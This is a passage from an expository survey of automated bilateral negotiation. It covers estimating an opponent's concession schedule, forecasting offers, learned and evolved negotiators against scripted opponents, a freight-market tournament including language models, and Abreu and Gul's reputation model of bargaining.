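The analysis so far assumes that the buyer knows the seller's formula. In practice, the buyer sees only prices. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field, explains that negotiators withhold private information for fear of exploitation, so their opponents have to infer it from the offers.

With a clock-driven seller, two offers can be enough. Suppose the buyer is offered a share of 0.316 at t = 2 and 0.447 at t = 4. Time has doubled and the offer has grown by a factor of 1.414, which is 2^(1/2), so 1/c = 1/2 and c = 2. The general formula is

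c = ln(t2/t1) / ln(g2/g1)

The buyer can calculate the deadline from either offer. Using the first, T = t1/g1^c = 2/0.316² ≈ 20. After four rounds the buyer knows the rest of the schedule, and with δ = 0.95 it can plan to stop at t = 9.7.

A buyer can express an offer as a share of the surplus only if it knows the seller's reservation value. A buyer that sees only prices might watch a seller open at $1,000 and come down to about $874 in round 2 and $821 in round 4. It can still infer c = 2 from the ratio of the two concessions. But a seller heading for $600 in round 20 would quote exactly these prices, and so would one heading for $800 in round 5 or $400 in round 45. The buyer cannot tell the three apart before round 5, however many error-free prices it sees.

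If the protocol announces the deadline, as it does for the generator, the ambiguity disappears and the buyer can infer the seller's limit from the schedule. Knowing that T = 20, the buyer can calculate that the seller will go down to $600. Even with prices rounded to the nearest dollar, it would estimate $596. If the deadline is private, the buyer can still work out t*, which depends only on c and r, but it can't be sure that the seller will still be bargaining then.

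Brzostowski and Kowalczyk, in *An Efficient Technique for Detecting Time-dependent Tactics in Agent Negotiations*, use this kind of calculation to detect whether an opponent is following a Faratin curve. They transform the opponent's series of offers so that every point on such a curve gives the same number, which determines c. One such transform multiplies the slope of the concession curve by the elapsed time and divides by the total concession so far. If the results vary a lot from point to point, the opponent probably isn't following a Faratin curve.

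In 25 simulated negotiations with a deadline of 20 and five concession factors on each side, the first transform estimated c to within about 1.5% for true values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. For c = 10 it gave about 10.1, with a wider spread, because the curve is almost flat by the time the negotiation ends.

Regression, the more common method, adjusts the parameters of a curve until it fits the observed offers as closely as possible. In the same negotiations, it estimated the larger concession factors almost exactly. But when the true value was 0.1, its estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.39, because the fitting procedure stopped at a curve that no small adjustment could improve. Its estimated error was still close to zero in these cases, so a negotiator relying on it would have been confident in a wrong estimate.

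Steep Boulware schedules are hard to identify early because the price falls slowly at first. With c = 0.2, the generator's price has fallen by only 39 cents by round 5 and by $12.50 by round 10. The buyer doesn't need a precise estimate of the concession factor, because at δ = 0.95 the best reply to any value below 0.975 is to wait until the deadline. The costly mistake is to confuse a seller who never concedes with one who will concede at the end, and their prices are practically identical in the early rounds.

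### Noisy offers, regression and Bayesian estimates

Real offers rarely follow a smooth curve. When a deal covers several issues, such as price, delivery and warranty, many packages are worth the same to the seller but quite different amounts to the buyer. A seller can therefore concede steadily by its own valuation while the value of its offers to the buyer moves erratically. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) reports that in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, only 25% of moves improved on the previous offer for the recipient.

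A buyer with more data points than parameters can average out some of this noise. *Predicting agents tactics in automated negotiation* (Hou, 2004) fits nonlinear regression curves to the opponent's previous offers and needs no earlier encounters with that opponent. In the technical report on the same work, *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, the agent uses the results to predict the opponent's deadline and reservation value, give up early on negotiations that can't succeed, and avoid letting promising ones run out of time. Hou combined the regressions with rules of thumb drawn from experiments and reports better deals than the standard tactics achieved.

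The method relies on the opponent using a single known type of tactic throughout. Chen and Weiss point out this restriction in *An Efficient and Adaptive Approach to Negotiation in Complex Environments*, and add that Hou considered bargaining over only one issue. If a seller combined time-based concessions with imitation, or changed tactics halfway through, its offers would fall outside the family of curves that the regression can fit.

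Bayesian estimation starts with a list of possibilities and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities after every offer. Suppose the buyer thinks the generator's seller is equally likely to have c = 1 (linear) or c = 5 (Conceder), and knows that each price includes normally distributed random variation with a standard deviation of about $50. In round 1, the linear seller's price should be near $980 and the Conceder's near $780. A price of $900 is about five times as likely to come from the linear seller as from the Conceder, so seeing it raises the buyer's probability for c = 1 from 50% to 83%.

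*An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning* applies the idea to the opponent's deadline and reservation offer together. The learning agent fits a regression curve for each hypothesis, compares the curves with the offers it has received, and shifts its belief towards the hypotheses that fit better. Prior beliefs are especially useful here because different combinations of deadline and reservation offer can fit the same offers. If a buyer knows that used generators of this kind never sell for less than $500, it can rule out the hypothesis that the seller is heading for $400 in round 45, which it could not do from the prices alone.

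### Forecasting with Gaussian processes

A buyer can also forecast the offers without assuming any formula. *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (Williams, Robu and colleagues, 2011) does this with a Gaussian process, a form of regression that allows for many possible curves. It gives a most likely value and a standard deviation for each future moment, and the standard deviation is generally larger for moments further ahead.

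The agent negotiated in real time with a 360-second deadline, and the two sides could exchange thousands of offers. It divided the session into 10-second windows and kept only the best offer it received in each. This reduced noise and kept the calculation fast enough to repeat during the negotiation.

After each window, the agent forecast the opponent's offers up to the deadline and computed the expected discounted value of settling at each of up to 101 evenly spaced moments. It chose the moment with the highest value, which is the same t* as before but calculated from a forecast instead of the formula. It then picked the demand with the highest expected value at that moment, weighing the greater value of a higher demand against its lower chance of being accepted. Until the next window, when it revised the plan, it conceded linearly from its current demand toward the planned one.

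The agent therefore concedes over time at a pace that depends on what it has seen. Williams and colleagues built it that way because they considered it impossible to tune a fixed concession factor without knowing anything about the opponent.

They tested it against the six best agents from the 2010 competition in three negotiation scenarios, each with and without discounting. With discounting, a deal at the deadline kept 37% of its value, almost the same as the 36% left after waiting 20 rounds with the generator at δ = 0.95. They repeated the whole tournament 20 times.

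The forecasting agent came first, with an average score of 0.846 on a scale normalised across the agents. Agent K, the winner of the 2010 competition, came second with 0.688. Most of the forecasting agent's advantage came from the largest scenario, where no other agent exceeded 62% of its score. In the smaller scenarios, it was sometimes behind, by up to 16%. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, they achieved 92% of the maximum possible average, which suggests that its patience didn't usually lead to a stand-off.

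A second version of the agent deliberately favoured risky, high-value outcomes, and so conceded more slowly. Its normalised score rose to 0.887, but its average earnings fell from 0.492 to 0.459. The normalised score rose because the slower concession hurt most opponents more than it hurt the agent. Agent K's earnings, for example, fell from 0.430 to 0.395. As with the linear script, lower earnings for the opponent did not necessarily mean higher earnings for the agent that held out.

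Williams and colleagues also tested whether their agent would remain a good choice if others adopted it. For five-agent tournaments with different mixtures of the top three strategies, they checked whether any single agent would earn more by switching. With the risk-neutral version, the mixture was stable only when every agent used the new strategy or every agent used an earlier one, IAMhaggler2010. When both versions of the new agent were available, neither took over completely, because an agent gains by holding out when the others concede readily but does better to settle sooner when they all hold out.

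The tournament shows that an agent can forecast concessions within a single negotiation, against opponents it hadn't faced before, and profit from the forecast. It doesn't isolate the exploitation of clock-driven schedules, because the researchers didn't know exactly how the opponents worked and supposed that some of them adapted. Chen and Weiss report that the agent finished third in the 2011 competition.

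### When the forecast misleads

Baarslag and Hindriks tested forecasts against opponents whose concessions were known to depend on time. In their model, a buyer compares the current offer with the expected value of refusing it. If the opponent makes completely random offers between 0 and 1, the buyer should accept anything when no more offers are coming. It should insist on at least 0.5, the average offer, when one more is coming, and at least 0.625 when two are. If the buyer knows every future offer exactly, it should wait for the best one. Their experiments had no penalty for delay, so without noise the best offer from a conceding opponent would be the last.

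They ran this rule in six negotiation scenarios against Faratin-style opponents with several concession factors, including some that never conceded. The opponents' reservation values were high, at 0.7 to 0.9 of their maximum, so even the best reply could gain little from them. With perfect knowledge of the coming offers, the rule beat every other method, as expected. It did less well with the Gaussian process used by Williams and colleagues, which overestimated future offers. The process learns from the best offer in each window, so its predictions reflect peaks more than ordinary offers, and the buyer refused good deals while waiting for better ones.

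Baarslag and Hindriks fixed this with a cruder forecast. They estimated the best future offer optimistically, as the predicted value plus two standard deviations, and treated every value between zero and that estimate as equally likely. This version did best among the agents without perfect knowledge. One of the stronger competitors was a plain Boulware script with no forecast, which did well simply by waiting while its opponents conceded.

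Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2013) warn in *Optimizing Complex Automated Negotiation using Sparse Pseudo-input Gaussian processes* that a tough, Boulware-like opponent can produce a misleadingly low prediction. The generator with c = 0.2 shows how this might happen. In round 10 the price is $988 and falling by about $6 a round. A buyer that extended this trend linearly would expect to pay $925 in round 20, when the actual price will be $600. If the buyer also used the forecast to set its offers, it would start raising them when the seller's price was about to drop sharply.

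Chen and Weiss guard against this by giving their agent a concession schedule of its own, a minimum target that falls over time by a Faratin-style formula. The agent generally ignores a forecast below that target, unless the gap is small enough that refusing would risk losing a reasonable deal.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for forecasting. The computation time for an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. They summarised the data with a small number of artificial points, which let their agent use many more time windows. The agent outperformed the top agents of the 2011 and 2012 competitions.

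Yesevi, Keskin and colleagues (2023), in *Time Series Predictive Models for Opponent Behavior Modeling in Bilateral Negotiations*, trained neural networks on records of past negotiations to predict the value of the opponent's next offer from the last five offers and the time remaining. Against a seller who opens by demanding everything, a buyer needs only a forecast of the next offer, because the growth rate of the offers can only fall. But against the Boulware seller who opens at $960, relying on that forecast alone would lead the buyer to accept $40 in the first round.

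## What trained negotiators did against scripted opponents

The buyers in the previous section either knew the seller's formula or modelled its offers. A learned buyer starts with neither the formula nor a model, and training may not bring it close to the best reply. Chang ran an early direct test of whether it does, using scripts for which the best time to stop is t* = 1/(cr).

### Learning when to accept

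In Chang's experiments, the two sides divided three issues at once. The learner valued the issues at 1, 2 and 3 points and the opponent valued them at 3, 2 and 1, so taking everything was worth 6 points to either side. If they did not agree within 20 rounds, the learner scored −1 instead of the usual zero.

The learner consisted of two neural networks, which both took the opponent's latest offer and the round number as inputs. The acceptance network output the probability of accepting the offer, and the offer network made counter-offers. Chang trained both with an actor-critic method, in which one part of a network chooses actions and another part predicts the reward. An action becomes more likely if its reward is higher than predicted.

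Against a linear opponent with no discounting, the acceptance network at first accepted roughly at random. Its negotiations then grew longer because later offers were better, until some ran past the deadline and the reward dropped sharply. Chang next tested acceptance with discounting, in 100 negotiations against each of seven scripts, with c ranging from 0.3 to 10.

The network's timing looks poor. Chang doesn't state the discount factor, but the other figures fit δ = 0.95. At that value, the best reply to a script with c = 2 is to stop after 9.7 rounds, and the network missed that by 5.9 rounds. Against a nearly linear script with c = 0.95, it missed the best stopping point by 11.6 rounds out of 20.

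### Why three issues change the timing

The formula is for a single issue, and with three issues the best time to stop can be much earlier. In a separate test, Chang used a linear opponent and δ = 0.94, for which the single-issue formula gives a stopping time of 16.2 rounds. But this opponent gave up the issues in order, starting with the one it valued least, which the learner valued most.

The opponent conceded 0.3 points a round by its own valuation. In the first 3.3 rounds, it gave up an issue worth 1 point to itself and 3 to the learner, and by round 10 it had also given up an issue worth 2 points to each side. The last ten rounds would bring the learner only 1 more point, from an issue worth 3 to the opponent.

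The learner can therefore get half of the total value after a sixth of the time. After that, the opponent's offers grow slowly, and their growth rate falls to the discount rate after 9.5 rounds, when a deal is worth 2.69 points. Chang's network settled after 5.7 rounds on average and earned 2.61 points, 97% of that value. When the opponent chose at random among packages that were equally good for itself, the network settled after 4.9 rounds and earned only 1.84, because many of those packages gave each side the issues it valued less.

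The same calculation makes the network look much better against the seven scripts:

| c | Best stop, one issue | Best stop, three issues | Network's stop | Best reward, three issues | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 3.48 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.40 | 4.32 |
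| 5 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.25 | 5.21 |

The last column depends on how one reads Chang's figures, which give the gap between each reward and the best possible reward with a single issue. The sizes of the gaps make sense only if the network earned more than the single-issue best, although Chang discusses them as shortfalls. At c = 10, for example, stopping one round too early or too late could lower a single-issue reward by at most about 0.1 points, but the listed gap is 0.91. With three issues, stopping when the network did should earn 0.71 points more than the single-issue best at c = 0.95, 1.26 more at c = 2 and 1.31 more at c = 5, which is close to the listed gaps of 0.71, 1.28 and 1.30.

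Chang describes the network as "accepting a little before the optimal time", which is a fair description when the benchmark accounts for three issues. The network accepted up to two rounds early and still earned at least 96% of the best possible reward.

The deadline explains some of this caution, at least when there is no discounting. In the last ten rounds, each extra round of waiting against a linear opponent gains the learner only 0.1 points. Near the end, waiting risks a deal worth almost 6 points, plus the penalty for an impasse, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the deadline is below about 1.5%. If an impasse scored zero, the limit would be about 1.7%, so losing the deal matters far more than the penalty.

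That doesn't explain why the network also stopped early against scripts where the best time was round 5 or 7. Another likely reason is that it had some chance of accepting in every round. Even a 10% chance per round gives a 65% chance of settling within ten rounds.

### Learning what to offer

The offer network had to learn to wait in a different way, by making offers for many rounds that the opponent would reject and then making one it would accept. Missing the deadline was less of a risk here because a clock-driven opponent accepts almost anything near the end.

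The program drew each counter-offer at random from a probability distribution, and the network set the distribution's centre and spread. Chang compared three kinds of distribution. After 3,000 training games against mixed opponents, each version played 400 games against a linear opponent with no discounting:

| Distribution | Average reward (out of 6) | Average rounds | Range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
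| Beta | 3.59 | 10.1 | 5.38 |
| Normal | 4.99 | 11.0 | 0.29 |
| Cauchy | 5.05 | 14.7 | 4.40 |

The beta distribution was slow to narrow, so its offers remained scattered. With the normal distribution, the network reliably settled on a single deal. The Cauchy distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so most of its offers were close to the network's best guess and a few were far away. Chang credits this mixture for the Cauchy distribution's slightly higher average, reported as 5.05 in the results table and 5.3 in the discussion.

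The average of 5.05 is 84% of the maximum, but much of it came from trading issues rather than waiting. The normal version learned to ask for all of the two issues it valued most and none of the third, which gave it 5 points and the opponent 3. A linear opponent accepts that deal from round 10, but with a single issue it would not have given up 84% of the surplus until round 17. The networks had no information about the opponent's preferences and found this trade from which offers it accepted. The Cauchy version waited almost four rounds longer than the normal one for an extra 0.06 points.

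### Other learners against the same scripts

Researchers had evolved strategies for this protocol well before Chang's work. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of strategies, scores them in play, and replaces the weak ones with slightly altered copies of the strong ones. In *Evolving Automata Play the Alternating-Offers Game*, Van Bragt and La Poutré (2001) used one to evolve finite automata, simple machines that move between a few internal states depending on what the other side does. In a round-robin tournament against opponents with fixed decision rules, the evolved automata found near-optimal strategies.

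*RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every move. The agent's inputs were the approximate value of each side's last two offers and the share of the time that had passed. In each round it could raise, lower or keep its demand. It followed a fixed rule for acceptance, taking any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make.

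Researchers trained an agent on six negotiation scenarios, the largest with 46,656 possible deals, against a Boulware script, a linear script and two versions of tit for tat. There was no discounting, so the best reply to the Boulware and linear scripts was to demand the maximum and wait. The agent learned to do this against both. After about 40,000 negotiations against the Boulware script, it averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.41 more than an agent that made random offers. Against the linear script, it scored at least 0.90 in every scenario.

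Holding out worked less well when the agent had to learn a single strategy for all four opponents. The agent still scored between 0.70 and 0.92 against the two scripts. Against tit for tat, it scored zero in four of the 24 test settings, all in scenarios where the two sides' interests were strongly opposed. Bakker and colleagues suggest that tit for tat concedes only in response to better offers, and that these scenarios leave little room to improve an offer without giving something up. They conclude that training on a mixture of opponents skewed the strategy towards the scripts because the agent could earn higher rewards against them.

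In the doctoral thesis *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) found a similar problem on a larger scale. The learner used a graph neural network, which can handle negotiations with different numbers of issues and options. Renting trained it for two million steps on randomly generated scenarios with a 40-round deadline. It did well against Boulware, linear and Conceder scripts, even in new scenarios.

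Renting then added agents from the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition to the training, including ChargingBoul. The learner's performance fell against every opponent, including the scripts it had previously beaten. Renting thinks this probably happened because the network received only the latest offers and a count of how often each option had come up, which was too little to tell opponents apart. Many competition agents also hold out until the last moment. To learn to outlast them, a network must make many moves that seem to make no difference before it reaches one that does.

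Learners can also fail by conceding too soon. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a buyer to bargain for a laptop with several sellers at once. The sellers used the Faratin tactics. The buyer scored −1 if it got no deal. A buyer that started from random behaviour and trained for 500 simulations agreed to deals within about a second, although it had at least two and a half minutes. Against Conceder sellers, its average score was between −0.38 and −0.88, depending on how far the two sides' price ranges overlapped. A negative score means it paid more than its own limit.

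A second buyer first learned to imitate an existing hand-written strategy and then received the same reinforcement training. When the price ranges overlapped by 60%, it averaged 0.29 against the Conceder sellers and closed 87% of its negotiations, while the strategy it had imitated averaged 0.27 and closed 81%. Bagga and colleagues trained their untaught buyer on far fewer negotiations than the 40,000 Bakker and colleagues needed, so it may have failed because it had too little practice. Its failure still suggests that a learner may not quickly discover the benefit of waiting, even against a seller that concedes early.

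### Opponents that respond

Chang also trained the networks against two kinds of tit for tat. The simple version copied the size of the learner's concessions, measured by its own preferences. The learner obtained all of the two issues it valued most. Tit for tat failed to protect this opponent because it tracked how much value it gave up but not which issues it traded, so its offers were inefficient.

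The more sophisticated version also matched each concession, but it used past offers to estimate the learner's preferences and chose the package it expected the learner to like best. Against this version, the learner settled after four moves, near the Nash bargaining solution for these preferences, where each side gets 4 points. Chang takes this as evidence that the learner exploits simple opponents and cooperates with more complex ones. However, only the games against the sophisticated version used discounting, which itself gives the learner a reason to settle quickly because delay reduces the value of a deal.

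In self-play, one network made offers and another decided whether to accept them. With δ = 0.95, the accepting network at first took any offer, and the offering network earned more. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting network began refusing offers until the deadline, and both scored −1. The offering network then made fairer offers.

Chang calls this a non-credible threat, since a rational player would not carry it out. That is correct for a single negotiation, but the two networks met thousands of times, and each impasse changed what the offering network did later. Chang compares the result to earlier evolutionary work on the ultimatum game, in which fair offers spread only once proposers could learn who had rejected low offers.

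Chang also tried a game in which the surplus grew by 30% each round, and the networks waited through almost all 20 rounds. Chang interprets this as cooperation winning out over rationality, by analogy with a game in which either player can end play at any time and take the larger share. But in alternating offers, waiting is also rational by backward induction. The party that makes the last proposal can expect more from the final round than the entire surplus of the round before, so it would refuse any earlier offer.

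Van Bragt, Gerding and La Poutré (2000), in *Equilibrium selection in alternating-offers bargaining models*, compared evolved agents with the equilibrium more directly. Rubinstein's model gives a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 about 84% of the surplus against a less patient buyer with a discount factor of 0.95. When the evolved agents had different discount factors, they divided the surplus less unevenly than this because the impatient agent pressured the patient one to agree early. In the equilibrium, an agent's impatience only makes it accept less.

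Evolved agents learned to trade concessions across issues before Chang's networks did. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation Processes by Evolutionary Simulation*, Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré gave the two sides different priorities over several issues and added a fixed chance that talks would break down. The agents found the deals that benefited both sides.

### Nine negotiators in one freight market

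Negotiators usually have rivals, so one who holds out for a better price may lose the business. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a tournament that put nine kinds of negotiator into the same simulated freight market. They included scripts, programs that search or optimise, programs that imitate a stronger negotiator, and two policies trained by reinforcement learning.

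Every shipper with goods to move bargained with every trucking carrier at the same time, over 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired them. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier they had a deal with, and carriers preferred the shipper that paid the most. A carrier could agree on a price but still end up without a load and earn nothing. In the balanced market, all nine kinds of negotiator took part on both sides. The researchers also ran markets with two of the nine kinds removed from one side, covering every possible pair.

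The simplest script is a concession schedule. With the exponent the researchers used, its acceptance threshold falls three quarters of the way by the halfway point, although they describe it as falling slowly at first. Each of the script's price concessions is half the size of the one before. In Faratin's terms, the script is closer to a Conceder than to a Boulware.

The table compares it with the reinforcement-learning policy that trained one negotiation at a time. Earnings are averages per negotiation, and brackets show the share of negotiations that ended in a match. A carrier's earnings are the price minus the usual rate for the route.

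| Role and market | Script | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, balanced | −$46 (93%) | $90 (62%) |
| Carrier, carriers scarce | −$19 (93%) | $142 (84%) |
| Carrier, shippers scarce | −$62 (94%) | $41 (16%) |
| Shipper, balanced | $1,094 (82%) | $1,125 (82%) |
| Shipper, carriers scarce | $801 (66%) | $779 (63%) |
| Shipper, shippers scarce | $1,213 (89%) | $1,234 (85%) |

As a carrier, the script came last in all three markets, though it nearly always found a load because its prices were low. As a shipper, it ranked second of nine in the balanced market, just behind the learned policy, but the top eight shippers did not differ significantly. When carriers were scarce, the script dropped to seventh and the learned policy to ninth, but no two shippers differed significantly.

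The learned policy's match rate as a carrier fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. In training it had faced one shipper at a time and no competing carriers, so it had never lost a customer by holding out. Its few loads paid roughly $250 above the usual rate, compared with about $145 in the balanced market. It still earned more than the script, but four other kinds of negotiator did better by finding loads more often.

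De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained a second policy whose reward depended on winning the match against rival agents. As a carrier, it found a load at least 92% of the time in every market, but it earned only $29 in the balanced one. As a shipper, it came last in two of the three markets. In one negotiation the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. They blame the training, which never varied the input describing the agent's other negotiations, so the policy couldn't learn to adjust its demands to its other options. They also note that the scripts had equally stable match rates without any competitive training.

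The tournament shows that a cheap, predictable carrier can do badly in a mixed market, but not how much of that result came from opponents exploiting its concession schedule. The script bargained with all nine kinds of counterpart at once, and the results do not break down its earnings by counterpart. Its losses could have come from learners that waited, programs that estimated its limit, or its own low prices. Delay within the 12 turns carried no penalty, so the results cannot test how discounting affects the best time to stop. The prices were synthetic, and all four researchers work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops negotiation software for this industry.

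In an extension, nine language models negotiated under the same rules. Each competed with three rivals on its own side of the market: the script, an optimising program and an imitation-trained program. The language models did significantly worse than the optimising and imitation-trained programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. They did worse than the script in ten comparisons and better in four, and another four were inconclusive.

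Two of those four wins are misleading because they came from models that rarely completed a deal and so scored zero most of the time, while the script, as a carrier, was losing money. The best language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper in the extension, but its lead was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B reached a deal in only 2.5% of its negotiations because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' single workstation. All nine were open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for the stronger models now available.

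### How the forecast compares with the results

Theory predicts which schedules a learner can exploit and when it will stop. Chang did not test these predictions, but the rewards allow a check. Two rational parties with δ = 0.95 dividing Chang's three issues would agree at once, with the proposer getting about 4.1 points and the responder about 3.9. A best reply earns more than 3.9 against scripts with c above about 2.0. With a single issue, the threshold was 2.9.

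Chang's network earned at least 4.3 points against the scripts with c = 3, 5 and 10, and less than 3.4 against those with c = 0.3, 0.95 and 1.5. These six results match the theory's forecast. At c = 2 the network earned 3.8, and which side of the threshold this falls on depends on whether discounting begins in round 1 or round 2. The evidence for the forecast is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single learner with one set of preferences and one discount factor.

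The forecast for the scripted side remains untested, because none of these studies measured what scripts with different concession factors earned when delay was costly. A designer choosing c would need that measurement. If the scripts behaved as calculated above, the nearly linear one earned about 2.3 points out of 6, and the one with c = 3 would have earned the most of the seven, about 3.2 points. With a single issue, a linear seller facing a patient buyer earned almost nothing. Negotiating over several issues protects the seller because the buyer has little reason to wait for concessions on the issue it values least.

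None of these studies varied a learner's deadline while keeping the script and discount rate the same. Bagga and colleagues varied the deadline, but with a hand-written buyer, and found only a minor effect on how many negotiations ended in a deal. In a single-issue negotiation, a longer deadline should not change the round in which the buyer stops, unless the buyer was waiting for the deadline. Learners might behave differently, because the agents that Bakker and colleagues and Renting trained received the time as a fraction of the deadline, not as a count of rounds. If such an agent learned to stop halfway through a 20-round negotiation, it could well wait until round 50 in a 100-round one, although the best time to stop would still be round 10.

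## When gradual concession is rational

The seller in Rubinstein's model has no reason to lower its price, because it learns nothing new from a refusal. But if the parties lack some information about each other, a rational party may hold out for a while and then give in. For example, the seller of the generator may not know whether the buyer will ever raise its offer, or when the buyer has to stop bargaining.

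### A party that might never give in

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) keep Rubinstein's impatient bargainers but add a chance that either one is a commitment type, a party that announces a demand, accepts any offer that meets it, and refuses everything else. A rational party can imitate a commitment type, and the other side can't tell the difference until the imitator gives in.

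Roger Myerson had studied a one-sided version in a 1991 textbook. Suppose the buyer is certainly rational, but the seller may be committed to a price of $840. A rational seller will keep pretending to be committed if it expects the buyer to give in soon. The buyer therefore gains nothing by waiting and agrees to $840 almost immediately. When the parties can make offers frequently, this happens no matter how small the chance of commitment is, and even if the buyer is somewhat more patient than the seller.

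If both sides might be committed, each tries to outlast the other, which economists call a war of attrition. Small concessions don't help, because a seller who cuts its price from $840 to $820 shows that it isn't committed, while the buyer still might be. The seller is then in the same position as Myerson's buyer and soon has to accept the other side's terms. Abreu and Gul prove that, as offers become more frequent, each party ends up either repeating its own demand or accepting the other's.

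Their result holds for almost any order of offers, as long as both sides can make them often. Rubinstein's split depends more on the procedure. If the parties are equally patient but the seller's refusals cause twice as much delay as the buyer's, the seller gets only about a third of the surplus.

### The concession hazard

Suppose the seller asks for $840 and the buyer offers $760, so each demands 60% of the $400 surplus, or $240. The party that gives in first gets $160, and the other gets the $240 it demanded.

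If the buyer waits another round, the $160 it could have now loses value, but the seller may give in, which would bring the buyer another $80. In equilibrium, the expected gain from waiting must equal the loss from delay. If the seller were more likely to give in, the buyer would always wait, and if the seller were less likely to, the buyer would concede at once.

Write i for the party that may give in and j for the party that is waiting. Their demands are αi and αj, and j's discount rate is rj. The concession hazard, λi, is the probability per unit of time that i gives in, given that it has not yet done so. Party j is indifferent between waiting and conceding when

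λi × (αj − (1 − αi)) = rj × (1 − αi)

The left side is the chance that i gives in, multiplied by what j gains when it does. The right side is what j loses by delaying the share it could accept now. Rearranging gives the formula in Abreu and Gul:

λi = rj(1 − αi) / (αi + αj − 1)

With δ = 0.95, r is 0.051, so λ is 0.051 × 0.4/0.2, or about 0.10 per round. Waiting one round costs the buyer about 5% of $160, or $8, and gives the buyer roughly a 10% chance of an extra $80, which is also worth $8.

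A buyer can plan which round to wait for against the dealer's linear script, but against this seller it knows only that the price has about a 10% chance of dropping from $840 to $760 in the next round. Its expected gain is $160 whether it accepts $840 now or waits, so a learner can't profit by waiting for a particular round. That gain is less than the buyer's Rubinstein share of $195.

The seller's gain does depend on which of these replies the buyer chooses. If the buyer gives in at once, a seller as patient as the buyer gains $240. If the buyer never gives in and the seller always concedes at the equilibrium rate, the seller's gain averages about $107 after discounting. The linear script earned $4 against a buyer with the same discount factor.

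No seller in this model cuts its price gradually within a single negotiation. The average price over thousands of negotiations would still fall smoothly from $840 towards $760, because the share of sellers who have given in grows each round. A researcher who looked only at that average could mistake random concessions for a schedule that a buyer could exploit.

### How refusals build a reputation

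Each refusal makes it more likely that a party is committed, because rational parties sometimes give in and committed ones never do. Suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of being committed. If the seller is still asking for $840 after 10 rounds, the buyer should put the chance that the seller is committed at 14%. It rises to 39% after 20 rounds and reaches 100% after about 29.

The hazard of 0.10 covers rational and committed sellers together. As committed sellers become a larger share of those still holding out, the rational ones must concede faster to keep the overall rate constant. A rational seller concedes at a rate of about 0.11 at the start and 0.17 in round 20. By round 29, every rational seller has conceded.

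Both reputations must reach 100% at the same time. If the seller's reached 100% in round 25 and the buyer's did not, every rational buyer still bargaining would give in at that moment. A rational seller in round 24 would then wait for the buyer to concede, which contradicts the constant rate of concession. If they would otherwise reach 100% at different times, the party whose reputation grows more slowly must concede at the start with some probability. If it doesn't concede then, its reputation rises enough for both to reach 100% together.

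The table applies these rules to three sales in which each side has a 5% chance of commitment. It lists rational parties' earnings as shares of the surplus.

| Situation | Seller's hazard | Buyer's hazard | Chance that the seller gives in at once | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand 0.6, both δ = 0.95 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| As above, but buyer's δ = 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 91% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
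| Both δ = 0.95, but seller demands 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 78% | 0.40 | 0.51 |

A patient buyer needs little compensation for waiting, so the seller's equilibrium hazard of conceding is low. The seller's refusals are then weak evidence of commitment, and it usually has to give in at the start. Asking for a higher price has a similar effect. If the seller asks for $920 instead of $840, the buyer has less to lose by waiting, so the seller's reputation grows slowly. The higher price does not increase the seller's earnings, and it raises the buyer's from $160 to $204.

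In the symmetric case, half of all negotiations end within three and a half rounds, and only one in 400 never ends, because both parties are committed. Delay still wastes a fifth of the surplus. Abreu and Gul show that this waste disappears as the chance of commitment approaches zero, provided that the parties can imitate commitment types with many different demands. The parties' shares then become inversely proportional to their discount rates, as they do in Rubinstein's model when offers are frequent. Relative patience affects the shares in both models, but in Abreu and Gul's it does so by changing how quickly each side builds a reputation for commitment.

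This all depends on commitment types being completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with a counterexample in which a stubborn party demands one share but would accept 80% of it. Its opponent might then offer that lower amount to test whether the party is stubborn, and a rational party could do better by refusing and continuing to bargain. The outcome could then depend on the details of the bargaining procedure again. Many negotiation programs will likewise accept less than they demand.

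A party's reputation in one negotiation can also affect its others. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one party bargains with several others who can all see when it concedes, so giving in to one reveals to the rest that it is rational. If a dealer selling two generators publicly drops to $760 for one buyer, the dealer can no longer pretend to the other that $840 is final.

### A laboratory test

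Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model on people in a paper with the same main title, *Bargaining and Reputation*. They introduced stubborn bargainers into the laboratory for the other participants to imitate. Under the theory, people who are free to settle should copy the stubborn demands and then hold out.

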